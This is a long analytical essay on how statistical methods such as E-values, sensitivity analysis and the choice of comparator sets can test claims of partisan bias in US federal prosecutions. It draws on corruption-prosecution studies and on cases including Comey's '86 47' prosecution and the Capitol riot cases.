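An E-value of 5.4 would often be reassuring in medicine. VanderWeele and Ding discussed a study in which formula-fed babies were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed babies to die of respiratory infections. The E-value was 7.2, and few overlooked differences between families would be so strongly linked to both feeding and death.

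Charging decisions are different because the strength of the evidence, which is often missing from the data, can have an enormous effect. Suppose prosecutors charge 40% of the people against whom they have strong evidence and nobody else. If they have strong evidence against 75% of opponents and 25% of others, they will charge 30% of opponents and 10% of others without any bias. Strong evidence is only three times as common among opponents, well below 5.4, but that is enough to explain the whole gap because prosecutors charge nobody without it.

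Unlike prosecutors, outside analysts usually do not know how strong the evidence is. A threefold gap in charge rates is therefore a good reason to examine the files, but weak proof of bias if nobody has examined them. An analyst with access could remove names and political details from each file, ask independent lawyers to grade the evidence, then match the cases again using those grades. This would work better for ordinary defendants than for politicians, whom the lawyers might recognise from the facts.

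The E-value also needs a measure of statistical uncertainty. If the gap between 30% and 10% comes from 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for RR runs from about 1.6 to 5.8, and the E-value for the lower end is only about 2.5. With 20 people in each group, the interval includes 1 (no difference), so that E-value falls to its minimum of 1.

Many studies report odds ratios instead of risk ratios, and confusing the two can exaggerate the result. The odds ratio for 30% against 10% is about 3.9, and putting it straight into the E-value formula would give about 7.2. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio first when the outcome is common, which here gives a more cautious E-value of 3.3. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* advises researchers to name the hidden factors they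 have in mind and compare the E-value with known effects. For a charging study, that means explicitly discussing the strength of the evidence.

An E-value does not account for bias in how people entered the records. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026) presents a method that considers this selection bias and hidden differences together. The paper applies it to New York police stops of young men, in which officers used force against Black and Hispanic men 2.3 percentage points more often than against white men in similar recorded circumstances.

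They first assumed a plausible amount of bias in whom police stopped, which strengthened the evidence of discrimination in the use of force. They then asked how much the odds of encountering a Black or Hispanic person could vary between officers working in the same setting. The result was no longer statistically significant if those odds differed by a factor of 1.33, which is the difference between a 50% and a 57% chance. Census data suggested that variation of this size was possible in most of the places they studied.

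A political study could apply the same approach to bias in referrals and hidden differences in evidence. If a small hidden difference could overturn its result, the study would not prove discrimination, but it also would not show that prosecutors treated both sides equally.

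## What studies of partisan prosecution have found

Much of the research on party bias among federal prosecutors followed a scandal in George W. Bush's second term. His administration had sought to replace nine US attorneys, some of whom had investigated Republicans for corruption or declined to charge Democrats. An internal Justice Department inquiry concluded that partisan considerations were an important factor in several of the removals, as Nyhan and Rehavi recount in *Tipping the Scales?* (2018). Researchers wanted to know whether such pressure had affected cases. None had a list of corrupt politicians, so they couldn't calculate what share of each party's were prosecuted, and each had to find another way to test for bias.

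### Counting Democrats and Republicans

Two retired professors, Donald Shields and John Cragan, counted the elected officials and candidates named in news stories and press releases about federal grand jury investigations. Shields began searching the web for these reports in 2004 and looked up each person's party. By the time he testified to Congress, he had 820 names from January 2001 to September 2007 (Shields, 2007, *An Empirical Examination of the Political Profiling of Elected Officials*). He compared these with a survey of 17,023 elected officials and with about 250 officials whom state and local prosecutors had investigated over the same period.

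| | Democrats | Republicans | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal investigations | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| State and local investigations | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Elected officials surveyed | 50% | 41% | 9% |

By these figures, a Democratic official was about 3.6 times as likely as a Republican one to appear in a federal investigation. Shields calculated that a gap this large had less than a one in 10,000 chance of arising by luck. The Justice Department replied that US attorneys do not consider party.

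Differences in who breaks the law, or in whose offences come to the FBI's attention, were always a more important rival explanation than luck, and the survey covers only who holds office. Critics pointed out that corruption investigations may cluster in big cities, which Democrats tend to run. Shields responded by pointing to the 71 county commissioners on his list, of whom 62 were Democrats and seven were Republicans, although Republicans slightly outnumber Democrats among commissioners nationally. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because big cities have county commissioners too.

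The comparison with state and local prosecutors is more useful because it holds offence type and period roughly constant. But Democratic district attorneys may prefer to leave awkward cases involving fellow Democrats to federal prosecutors. If many did so, the federal list would include more Democrats even if federal prosecutors were impartial. Shields also counted anyone who had received a subpoena for records or testimony, and a single inquiry into a city council could add several names.

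The pattern also changed as the list grew. In These Times' *fair and balanced department of justice* reported that among the first 375 names, local Democrats outnumbered local Republicans by 262 to 37, but statewide and federal politicians were split almost evenly, 36 to 30. Shields first suggested that press attention had prevented bias against prominent people. In the longer list, prominent Democrats were over-represented as well, and he attributed this to investigations during the 2006 election campaign. Because he could reconcile either result with partisan bias, neither was a strong test of it.

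### Comparing sentences

*Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions* (Gordon 2009) uses an outcome test based on sentence length, which avoids having to estimate how many officials in each party are corrupt. A biased prosecutor will pursue opponents over minor corruption but charge allies only when the corruption is serious, so opponents should receive shorter sentences on average.

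One party's corrupt officials might simply commit milder offences than the other's. Gordon therefore compared state and local corruption cases from 1998 to 2000, under Bill Clinton, with cases from 2004 to 2006, under Bush. If Democrats' offences were milder, their sentences should have been shorter under both presidents. These were the average prison terms, in months:

| | Republicans | Democrats |
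|---|---|---|
| Under Bush | 28.4 | 20.1 |
| Under Clinton | 12.4 | 18.9 |

Under each president, members and associates of his own party received longer sentences. The Republican–Democratic gap shifted by nearly 15 months between the two administrations, with a one-sided p-value of 0.06. The more common two-sided test would roughly double that value. Among public employees the shift was about 30 months and much less likely to be due to chance, but that figure depends on only eight Republicans in the Bush sample. Adjusting for differences between defendants gave an overall shift of 16 to 33 months, depending on the method.

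Gordon concluded that partisan bias existed under both presidents. He thought the sentencing results probably understated the bias under Bush and overstated it under Clinton, but the comparison can measure only the combined bias of the two administrations.

Gordon's samples also help interpret Shields's count. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 49 to 28 even under Clinton, a Democrat, so bias by Bush's prosecutors cannot account for the whole Democratic surplus. But the ratio roughly doubled under Bush, to 84 to 23. Clinton's years are not a neutral baseline either. If his prosecutors were too ready to charge Republicans, as Gordon's results suggest, an impartial department would have produced a higher ratio than Clinton's.

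### Charges before elections

Nyhan and Rehavi objected that prosecutors influence sentences through plea bargaining, so a sentence is not an independent measure of how strong or serious a case was. They looked at the date of the charges instead. They used Justice Department records of the state and local corruption cases that US attorneys filed between February 1993 and December 2008. They identified 1,931 of the 2,544 defendants from court files and linked 489 of them to a party using news coverage and other public information.

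Nyhan and Rehavi assume that cases against each party become ready at a fairly smooth rate, so a sudden change in the partisan mix of cases on Election Day would suggest that prosecutors were choosing when to file. Among people charged within 24 weeks of an election, prosecutors had filed 70% of the cases against the opposition before the vote, compared with 55% of those against the president's party. Nyhan and Rehavi estimated that the probability that a charged partisan belonged to the opposition fell by about 50 percentage points at the election. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8 to 92 points, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

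Prosecutors also charged opponents faster. The median time from receiving a case to filing charges was 15 weeks for the opposition and 45 weeks for the president's party. There was no similar break at Election Day for defendants without party ties, or around imaginary elections in years without real ones. The result also held without the cases that had reached prosecutors within 12 weeks of an election, which makes it less likely that investigators were responsible for the timing. Assistant US attorneys who filed relatively more of their pre-election cases against the opposition were more likely to become US attorneys later.

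The researchers did not find that prosecutors brought weaker cases against opponents. Both groups faced initial charges of about the same seriousness and were about equally likely to be convicted. However, opponents faced 51% more counts but pleaded guilty to only 22% more, which could mean that prosecutors had overcharged some of them.

Like Gordon, they found longer sentences for defendants from the president's party, but they explained them differently. Prosecutors seemed to offer those defendants worse plea deals, perhaps for fear of looking partial. The gap disappeared after the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *United States v. Booker* gave judges more freedom over sentences. If those defendants had committed worse crimes, judges should have kept giving them longer sentences.

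The same sentencing gap therefore served as evidence of favours to allies in one study and of harshness towards them in the other. The plea-bargaining explanation has more data behind it, and the *Booker* decision provides a natural check that Gordon lacked. But most of the Bush-era period Gordon studied came after *Booker*, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile.

A charge in October may do more political damage than one in December, but the earlier date does not show that the defendant would not have been charged under another president. The study also excluded federal officials, so it offers little evidence about people like James Comey.

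A 2016 study by Downey, summarised by Nyhan and Rehavi, comes closer to testing who gets charged. It found that union leaders were significantly more likely to be indicted after a congressional candidate they had endorsed narrowly lost, in cases from the Labor Department's office for union oversight. Unions that endorse narrow winners should be similar to those that endorse narrow losers, so losing an ally in Congress is a plausible cause. However, the finding concerns protection by legislators, not a president's wish to punish his critics.

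### A list of Trump's opponents

These studies of corruption cases end in 2008. For Trump's second term, the best-known collection is Protect Democracy's *Tracking retaliatory use of arrests, prosecutions, and investigations by the Trump administration*. On 31 July 2026 it had 36 entries, and the group said most of the cases had failed.

The tracker covers selected federal actions since January 2025 that the group considers retaliatory. The group applies its three questions about political interference, unequal treatment, and whether courts and grand juries have upheld the government's actions. It pays particular attention to whether the administration already saw the person as an opponent.

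Because the third test considers how cases fare in court, some of the list's failure rate comes from how the group chose cases. The group would have less reason to include an opponent whose case went smoothly. It did include Hannah Dugan, a Wisconsin judge whom a jury convicted of obstructing an immigration arrest, and John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, who had reportedly agreed to plead guilty to keeping classified information. But the group had no rule for including every opponent whom prosecutors charged, so nobody can tell how many similar cases are missing.

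The total also depends on how one counts, because the 36 entries become 28 matters if five Minnesota officials count as one matter and five members of Congress as another. The tracker marked 12 of the 28 as failed and 13 as ongoing. Fewer than half had therefore failed by that date, but most of those that had ended had failed. "Failed" also covers very different outcomes, including two that do not show how strong the government's evidence was. Officers forced Senator Alex Padilla out of a press conference and released him without charge, and Letitia James's case collapsed over the prosecutor's appointment.

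Protect Democracy mentions Trump's allies only occasionally, as contrasts. It compares Lisa Cook, the Federal Reserve governor accused of mortgage fraud, with two of Trump's cabinet members, Scott Bessent and Lori Chavez-DeRemer, who reportedly made the same alleged error without facing prosecution. These are promising comparators because the same Justice Department could have pursued all three. The comparator for Comey's seashell post is weaker. The conservative commentator Jack Posobiec posted "86 46" in January 2022, when Joe Biden was president, so Biden's prosecutors were the first who could have charged him but didn't.

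Protect Democracy's tracker starts from opponents already in legal trouble, much as a reporter's search starts from an indictment, so the allies it mentions are not a matched comparison group. Protect Democracy has also filed briefs supporting several people on the list, including Comey and James. The tracker's dated entries are still a useful starting point, and the briefs don't make its facts wrong, but they give the other side a reason to want an independent count.

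### Grand juries that refuse

If prosecutors are bringing weak cases against opponents, a grand jury should reject some of them, even though it hears no defence. The Bureau of Justice Statistics recorded 11 grand jury refusals in fiscal 2010, when there were about 162,000 federal prosecutions. Many of those prosecutions did not need a grand jury, so the refusal rate among cases that grand juries considered was higher than one in 15,000, but still tiny.

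CBS News reported that by late February 2026 a defence lawyers' database contained 11 recent prosecutions in which the government had failed to obtain an indictment. One was an attempt to charge six Democratic members of Congress over a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. The total matches the 2010 figure by coincidence, and the two are not comparable, because the 2010 count came from the government's own records, whereas the lawyers could list only refusals that became public. Just Security, which keeps its own tables, warns that they are incomplete for the same reason and that grand juries do not explain their decisions.

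A stronger indication came in November 2026, when magistrate judge Zia Faruqui wrote in an opinion that the grand jury had refused more cases in the past year than in the previous ten years combined. *U.S. federal judge describes and exposes President Trump's utter incompetence* (Zuesse, 2026) excerpts the opinion. That is a large change, but calculating a refusal rate would require the number of cases that prosecutors presented.

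One rival explanation is that the cases are in places where jurors dislike Trump. The Associated Press' *Key findings of an AP analysis examining federal prosecutions of protesters* covers 166 federal cases against people in four Democratic-led cities at the centre of protests against the administration, and reports that aggressive charges often failed in court. Yet Washington's jurors leaned Democratic long before refusals became common, so venue alone can't explain the increase, though jurors may have grown more hostile since 2025. Juror hostility also wouldn't explain the rulings by judges, and Just Security notes that Trump appointed some of the judges who have blocked the government.

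Inexperience is another possible explanation. Protect Democracy says the department lost many career lawyers and stripped its Public Integrity Section of the job of reviewing cases against politicians. Without experienced colleagues or that review, prosecutors may present a sound case badly. The US attorney's office in Washington had also begun declining far fewer cases of every kind, which would send more weak cases to grand juries regardless of the suspects' politics.

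Comparing political cases with ordinary gun and drug cases in the same courthouse could help separate these explanations. Poor staffing or a general policy of charging more people should raise refusals in both. A rise only in political cases would suggest either that the evidence in them is weaker or that jurors object to the prosecutions themselves.

Indictments need the same scrutiny as grand juries' refusals to indict, because in a tally of refusals, an indictment would count as a success for prosecutors even if misconduct helped them obtain it. Prosecutors obtained an indictment against Kat Abughazaleh, a former Democratic congressional candidate, and five other people over a protest in Broadview, Illinois. They dropped the remaining charges in May 2026 after apparent misconduct before the grand jury came to light. According to reports cited by Protect Democracy, prosecutors may have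 kept grand jurors who disagreed with the case from taking further part.

### Floris and Benavides

Prosecutors can also begin with a criminal complaint, and a judge may then have to decide whether there is probable cause. In October 2026 they filed one against Nikki Floris and Bradley Benavides, the two former FBI officials whose case Faruqui threw out on 2 November. Both had worked on countering foreign interference in elections. Prosecutors alleged that the two had lied in voluntary interviews with a House committee in 2023 about what they knew of FBI investigations involving Hunter Biden.

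Faruqui issued a 48-page opinion on 24 November. He found that the government had not shown that most of the disputed statements were false, or that any false ones were deliberate, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Accuses Trump DOJ of Weaponising Law Enforcement* (2026). The FBI agent on the case had not been allowed to interview either official, so he had little way of learning how they had understood the questions. The complaint also contained mistakes about basic facts.

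The Associated Press explained that prosecutors normally use a complaint when they need to take someone into custody quickly. Faruqui saw no such need here and inferred that the government was afraid a grand jury would refuse to indict. IBTimes UK's *'Cannot Be Ignored'* (2026) reported that he also found no legal deadline that could explain why the department announced the charges 11 days before the midterm elections. He concluded that prosecutors had hurried to please Trump and influence the vote.

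A Justice Department spokesperson disagreed, saying the ruling appeared to suggest that senior officials could escape accountability for false statements to Congress, and that the department would follow the evidence and the law (IBTimes UK's *Trump DOJ Suffers Court Setback as Judge Dismisses Case*). Attorney General Todd Blanche and Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, defended the charges, and Republican Senator Chuck Grassley welcomed them. Prosecutors may still ask a grand jury to indict.

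Failure to show probable cause is stronger evidence of a weak case than an acquittal would be, because the standard is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. A judge made this decision and gave reasons, so the politics of Washington's jurors can't explain it, though it is only one judge's view of a single case.

The date fits the pattern that Nyhan and Rehavi found, but the speed is less remarkable than it sounds. About 13 weeks passed between the FBI director's order to investigate and the complaint, close to the 15-week median for opposition defendants in their data. The two periods start at different points, since theirs began when prosecutors received a case, often after an investigation. The timing of the director's order, the day after Trump's televised speech, is better evidence of political selection.

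### Complaints about the Biden Justice Department

Pam Bondi, then attorney general, told a House committee in February 2026 that she had taken office after years of "political weaponization" (NHPR's *The Justice Department is not acting like it used to* (2026)). Republicans' complaints about the Biden years include overly harsh treatment of Trump and his supporters and overly lenient treatment of Biden's son.

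Hunter Biden's case drew accusations that he was treated too harshly and that he was treated too leniently. In 2023, House Republicans published testimony by two Internal Revenue Service employees about the investigation of his taxes, and the committee's chairman said it revealed unequal enforcement and interference (Mishler (2025), in *Judge Tosses IRS Agents' Suit Against Hunter Biden's Attorney*). Courts rejected Hunter Biden's own claim of selective prosecution, but they have had no comparable occasion to rule on the Republican complaint, because outsiders have almost no legal way to challenge a decision not to charge someone else. The two agents sued Biden's lawyer for defamation and lost in 2025, but that ruling was about free speech and did not address whether tax enforcement was unequal.

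Trump's own claim of selective prosecution concerned the federal charges over his attempt to overturn the 2020 election. His lawyers pointed to politicians who had disputed earlier elections or put forward rival electors without being prosecuted. Judge Tanya Chutkan rejected the claim in August 2024. She reasoned that those politicians were not valid comparators because prosecutors had charged Trump with knowingly making false statements to further criminal conspiracies and obstruct the certification of the vote, not merely with disputing a result.

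Her distinction is sound, but it left Trump with no close comparators. The department dropped the case after he won the 2024 election, so there is also no verdict to use in an outcome test. Rahmani, a former prosecutor, told the Washington Examiner that he understood why Trump felt unfairly treated, but called some of the current prosecutions "ridiculous".

People charged over the storming of the Capitol had a larger set of comparators. Several argued that prosecutors had been far more lenient towards left-wing protesters who attacked a federal courthouse in Portland, Oregon, in 2020. In December 2021 Judge Trevor McFadden, a Trump appointee, refused one Capitol defendant discovery. He criticised the government's leniency in Portland but held that the two events differed too much to support the claim.

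Most of the more than 1,500 people charged over the Capitol attack pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial, so an outcome test would show little sign of weak cases. Trump's supporters objected that the trials took place in Washington, before hostile jurors. Anyone who discounts the recent grand jury refusals to indict because of juror hostility must also discount the jury convictions, but not the many guilty pleas and verdicts by judges.

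## How the choice of comparators decides the result

Suppose investigators look into six opponents of the government for misleading a bank, and prosecutors charge three of them, or 50%. One analyst compares the six with the 400 other people in the state whom investigators caught misleading a bank over five years. Prosecutors charged 12 of those people, or 3%. A second analyst keeps only the 30 who lied repeatedly about loans of more than $1 million. Prosecutors charged nine of them, or 30%.

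If prosecutors treated the opponents like everyone else, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly k charges among n people:

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here p is the baseline charging rate, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Adding the results for three, four, five and six charges gives the chance of at least three:

| | Broad set | Narrow set |
|---|---|---|
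| Baseline | 12 of 400 (3%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Chance of exactly three charges | 0.049% | 18.5% |
| Chance of four or more | 0.001% | 7.0% |
| Chance of three or more | 0.05% (5 in 10,000) | About 26% |

The first analyst would report strong evidence of unequal treatment and the second would report nothing unusual, even though both did the arithmetic correctly.

The records help in choosing between the two comparator sets. Nine of the 12 people charged were among the 30 who told repeated lies about large loans. Of the other 370, prosecutors charged only three, or 0.8%. Prosecutors evidently cared about the size and number of the lies, so the first analyst was wrong to ignore both. But the narrow set is right only if all six opponents also told repeated lies about large loans, so the analysts should be arguing about what is in the six files. If three opponents did and three told a single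 small lie, the chance of at least three charges at these rates is about 3%.

The formula also assumes that charging decisions are independent. Suppose the six opponents were two groups of three business partners, and prosecutors always charge partners together. At a 3% rate per group, the chance that at least three opponents are charged rises from 0.05% to about 6%. Political cases often have this problem, because one investigation can produce several defendants.

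The second analyst's 26% is also much less precise than it looks, because the comparator set is small. Nine charges out of 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 15% to 49%, and over that range the chance of three or more charges rises from about 5% to about 64%.

### Comey's three prosecutions

The Justice Department has brought three cases against James Comey since September 2025, and each needs a different comparator set.

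| Case | Allegation | Natural comparators | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2025 | False statements to Congress and obstruction | Witnesses suspected of misleading Congress | Dismissed in November 2025 |
| North Carolina, April 2026 | Threatening the president with "86 47" | Other people who used the slogan | Trial postponed to early 2027 |
| Washington, October 2026 | A leak to the press in 2016 | Officials investigated over similar leaks | Judge put off a decision on 30 October |

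In the Virginia case, Comey's *Motion and Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2025) alleged that the government had singled him out because of his speech and President Trump's personal hostility. Prosecutors answered that he had not pointed to similarly situated people who went unprosecuted, according to Roll Call's *Justice Department defends criminal case against James Comey* (2025). Judge Cameron Currie never had to settle the point, because she dismissed Comey's case and Letitia James's on the ground that Lindsey Halligan had no lawful authority to bring them (Manes and Lemmie, 2025).

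Comparators for that charge would have been hard to agree on. Many officials have told Congress things that turned out to be wrong, but a false statement is a crime only if the official knew it was false. To show that another witness was similarly situated, the defence would have had to establish what the question meant, what the witness knew and how strong the evidence was. Prosecutors could have disputed each point for every proposed comparator.

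The Washington case has the same difficulty, since most leak investigations are secret. It also began unusually, because prosecutors, with the ten-year time limit about to expire, filed a type of charging document that normally requires the defendant to give up the right to a grand jury, which Comey had not done. They were still presenting evidence to a grand jury when the judge held a hearing, according to KSL's *Judge puts off decision in Comey case as prosecutors pursue new indictment*. A good baseline would therefore include how often prosecutors file this type of document to avoid missing a time limit.

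The seashell case is much easier to compare with others, because the alleged crime is a public message of four digits.

### Who else said "86"

In restaurant slang, to "86" something is to get rid of it or refuse to serve it. A less common meaning is to kill. Comey's lawyers asked Judge Louise Flanagan in July 2026 to dismiss the charges or at least order discovery. Comey's *Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2026), which argues that the post was not a threat, lists other political uses of the word. A former Republican official founded a campaign committee called "Eighty-Six Trump" in 2019. Gretchen Whitmer, the Democratic governor of Michigan, appeared on camera in 2020 with an "86 45" pin on a table behind her. In 2024 Matt Gaetz, then a Republican congressman, announced that "we've now 86'd" three leaders of his own party.

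The selective prosecution claim relies on a shorter list. Comey's *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2026) emphasises three people:

- Jack Posobiec, the conservative commentator, posted "8646" while Joe Biden was president.
- Paul Gosar, a Republican congressman, shared a video that showed him attacking Biden.
- Joe diGenova, a lawyer allied with Trump, said that Chris Krebs, whom Trump had fired as head of the federal cybersecurity agency, should be "drawn and quartered".

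The reply also sets out the government's objections to answer them. Prosecutors said the context of a statement matters more than its wording. In Comey's case, the context included his years as a mafia prosecutor and FBI director and a novel he was about to publish. They said some comparators had used conditional or past-tense language, or had not been talking about a sitting president. They also said there was no other evidence to support charging four of the people on the defence's list.

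Some of these distinctions are reasonable. Gaetz's statement that "we've now 86'd" three politicians describes something that had already happened, so it can't have been a threat against them. DiGenova was talking about a former official, and one of the two laws in Comey's case protects only the president and a few others. But none of the distinctions rules out Posobiec as a comparator, because his post had the same form as Comey's and was about the president at the time. Comey's lawyers say the government's brief did not mention Posobiec or diGenova.

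They also argue that context makes Posobiec's post look worse. He had earlier spread false claims about child abuse at a restaurant, and an armed man then went there and opened fire. The defence only has to show that, if context can make posting four digits a crime, prosecutors had at least as much context in his case. It doesn't have to show that his post was a threat.

Biden's Justice Department did not charge Posobiec, a critic of the administration, for posting the slogan. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so Trump's Justice Department could still have charged him when it indicted Comey, but it did not reopen the matter. Posobiec's case is therefore probably better evidence of what is normal than of favouritism.

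### The novel and the mafia

The first of the government's two arguments about context concerns Comey's novel, *FDR Drive*, which was due out five days after the post. It includes a passage about a "charismatic leader" who inspires violence over the internet while avoiding any direct connection to it. Prosecutors said Comey was such a leader and had sent his followers a coded message, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ says 'charismatic leader' James Comey's 'eerily on-the-nose novel'*. Comey's lawyers replied that the book can't explain why agents reacted so strongly to the post, because it wasn't yet on sale. That is a fair point about the first days of the investigation but a weaker one about the charges, which came 11 months later. In any case, the book's hero is a prosecutor who pursues the person inciting the violence, as PBS's *No serious dispute that Comey's seashell post could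 be read* recounts.

The second part of the theory is that a former mafia prosecutor would have known that "86" could mean "kill". Parloff describes the search for evidence of this in *The FBI proved Comey's innocence. The DOJ indicted anyway* (2026). The FBI found no relevant use of the term in its own database, the files of a mafia case that Comey took to trial in 1993, or 36 transcripts from the trial. Investigators interviewed a former mafia member who gave the theory some support, but they did so only after the indictment.

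If a court accepted both parts of the argument, a proper comparator would have to be a former mafia prosecutor with a large following who used the slogan days before publishing a novel about political violence. Only Comey fits that description, so the group's charging rate would be 100% and there would be no one else to compare him with.

### The Secret Service's one-day rule

The Secret Service, which protects the president, offers a better way to draw the line. On the morning after Comey's post, it told its agents to treat "8647" as a possible coded threat. Parloff reports that it withdrew the instruction less than 13 hours later because there were too many examples to document. A senior official wrote that agents should go back to business as usual unless someone combined the numbers with incitement to violence or "egregious and threatening language".

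Long before anyone filed charges, officials adopted this written rule, for practical reasons, to decide which uses of the slogan deserved attention. Under that rule, the comparators are people who used the numbers without violent words, as Comey did in his post captioned "Cool shell formation on my beach walk". The rule came after his post, so it is not fully independent of his case. But the agency had no obvious reason to write a lenient rule to help him while the president was publicly accusing him of calling for an assassination.

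Nobody has counted how many people belong in that set. Amazon records subpoenaed by Comey's lawyers give some idea of the scale. Between January 2017 and the day of his post, sellers offered more than 200,000 products marked "8645", "8646" or "8647", and Amazon received no law enforcement inquiries about them. Product listings are a poor substitute for posts, because one seller can list thousands of items and selling a shirt is different from publishing a message about the president. Even so, the charging rate for the bare slogan must be very close to zero. Andrew McCarthy, a former prosecutor and Fox News commentator, wrote that the department had charged only Comey for using "86" in connection with a president, according to Mediaite's *Fox's Andy McCarthy Shreds 'Flailing' Trump AG Over the James Comey Case*.

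Comey's lawyers also compared how officials handled his case with their usual practice. They say that prosecutors usually move quickly to charge people who threaten the president, but took 348 days to indict Comey. The Secret Service had classified the matter as one it would not refer to prosecutors, but the FBI carried on with the case. The government said the delay showed that the investigation was genuine. The defence answered that almost all the evidence dated from the first week, and that the government had offered no proof that the FBI commonly takes over cases another agency has dropped. A count of such takeovers would be a useful second baseline, and the government has the records to produce one.

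One innocent explanation for the timing is that the danger to the president had grown, which could justify a stricter policy towards threats. Good Morning America noted that the indictment came three days after a gunman attacked a dinner Trump was attending. But such a policy should have led to charges against other people who used the slogan, and the defence cites a *New York Times* report from the following weekend in which Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said others would not be charged as Comey was.

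In June 2026 another judge, Randolph Moss of the federal court in Washington, ruled that an "86 47" flag was "core protected speech", according to Above the Law. His ruling doesn't bind Flanagan, and it concerned the meaning of the words, not the choice of defendant. But it makes it harder to argue that the slogan alone is a threat.

Flanagan had not decided the motion by late October, when Roberts wrote that the case might well go to trial. PJ Media's *Federal Judge Delays Comey's Trial for Threatening Trump Until Early 2027* (2026) says she postponed the trial partly to deal with the pending motions. If she finds that the post was not a threat, she may never rule on the comparators.

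### Portland and the Capitol

The comparators in *United States v. Judd* (2021) were much less similar to the defendant. David Judd faced charges over the assault on police officers in a Capitol tunnel on 6 January 2021. He asked for discovery, arguing that prosecutors had treated left-wing rioters in Portland more leniently. Both groups had attacked federal buildings and the officers defending them, and prosecutors had dropped many of the Portland cases.

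Judge Trevor McFadden, who now also has Comey's leak case, refused because he found that the Portland rioters had mostly attacked at night, when the courthouse was largely empty. The Capitol rioters attacked in daylight, and many got inside while members of Congress and their staff were there. This put civilians in much greater danger, which gave prosecutors a lawful reason to treat the Capitol cases as more serious.

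That reasoning is convincing for people charged with entering the building or disrupting Congress, but less so for an assault on a police officer, because an officer hit by a firework in Portland is hurt just as badly. McFadden compared two events, while a charge concerns what one person did. A closer comparison would have matched individual assaults by weapon, injury and video quality, then checked how often prosecutors dropped each kind of case. The different setting could still justify a heavier sentence in Washington, but it would not so easily explain dropping a well-documented assault case in Portland.

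Such a comparison would have been hard to interpret, since two different US attorneys' offices handled the cases and a difference in treatment could reflect local habits. Judd would also have needed the Portland files to make the comparison, and those were among the records he was requesting.

The comparison in *Judd* failed because of a factual difference between the riots that anyone could verify. In Comey's seashell case, by contrast, the government's main distinctions depend on a disputed reading of a novel and on knowledge that the FBI could not show he had.

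### How each side can tilt the comparison

Prosecutors and defendants both have an interest in the choice of comparators. In the table, "documented" means someone has made the argument in a real case, whether or not in good faith.

| Move | Who gains | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add conditions until nobody matches | Prosecutors | Blanche's answer about Posobiec | Documented |
| Widen the set until very different cases count | Either side | The government's "dozens" of threat cases | Documented |
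| Pick famous allies whom nobody charged | The defence | Comey's list | Documented |
| Change the period or the district | Either side | "8646" under Biden; Portland in *Judd* | Documented, but any intent to mislead is inferred |
| Charge a few unknown people to create precedents | Prosecutors | None known | Inferred |

Blanche made the first two moves within days of each other. Mediaite's *CBS's Major Garrett Grills AG Blanche* reported that when a CBS interviewer asked him about Posobiec, he replied that "you cannot compare" and that every investigation is different. Straight Arrow News' *Todd Blanche says DOJ indictment of Comey is about more than just* reported that he also said the department had charged "dozens and dozens" of people that year with threatening Trump and others. He treated Comey's case as unique in the first answer and as routine in the second. Both could be true only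 if he was not offering the dozens of cases as comparators.

Comey's lawyers say the government's brief made a similar claim about dozens of cases without describing the conduct in them. They add that the one case it cited involved a man who had threatened to kill Biden, his family and the Secret Service officer investigating him. A list like this has the same flaw as the one in *Armstrong*, because everyone on it was charged. It shows that prosecutors take threats seriously, but not how they treat people who post a slogan.

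Defendants can widen the set too, as the defence did in the Wilson arson case by counting every fire in the district. They can also pick comparators by name. A list of famous allies whom nobody charged has a charging rate of zero however fair the prosecutors are, because the defence would have left out anyone who was charged. Such a list can include a close match, such as Posobiec, but it can't be used to estimate a charging rate.

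Changing the comparators' dates or district is harder to spot, because any period seems reasonable. The US attorney's office in Washington declined a much smaller share of its cases in fiscal 2025 than it had a few years earlier. A defendant charged there in 2025 would prefer a baseline from the earlier period, and could reasonably argue that it avoids a period of political interference. The prosecutor would prefer a 2025 baseline because it reflects the policy in force at the time.

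There is no public evidence that prosecutors have charged unknown people to protect a case against a famous one, but it would be easy to do. In the invented example, if prosecutors charged six more people from the narrow set, its charging rate would rise from 30% to 50%, and the chance of three or more charges among the six opponents without selective enforcement would be 66%. In the broad set, the same six charges would raise that chance only from 5 to 16 in 10,000.

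Two statements show how prosecutors in the seashell case could get the chance to add comparators by charging more people. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, complained in May 2025 about agents having to pursue "copycat threats" after Comey's post. Blanche left open the possibility of investigating Whitmer over her pin, according to Michigan Public's *After Comey indictment, acting AG leaves door open to Whitmer investigation* (2026). Charging Whitmer would do little for the government's case, since she is another of Trump's opponents, but charging several obscure people who posted the slogan would help more. A simple safeguard is to count only decisions that prosecutors made before they began investigating the defendant.

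### Testing the safeguards

An analyst who can try many comparator sets will sometimes find bias where there is none. With ten independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Sets drawn from the same people overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%. Writing down who belongs in the set before looking at who was charged removes the opportunity to try many sets.

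The rule has to cover the opponents as well as the comparators. If the analyst in the invented example also counted four opponents who had been investigated but not charged, the result would be three charges out of ten. In the broad set, the chance of at least three charges would rise from 5 to 28 in 10,000.

This safeguard is weak when a case is famous. Everyone who followed the Comey story knew that prosecutors had not charged Posobiec, so no lawyer on either side could write a rule without knowing the outcome. The next best option is a rule someone else wrote for another purpose, such as the Secret Service's instruction. Fixing a rule early also doesn't make it a good one. If the first analyst had committed to the broad set in advance, the analysis would still have ignored the size of the lies.

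Publishing the results under every defensible comparator set works well in the invented example. A reader would see 5 in 10,000, 3% and 26% side by side and learn that the answer depends on how serious the opponents' lies were. Like the sensitivity analysis for hidden factors, this shows what would have to be true for the finding not to hold.

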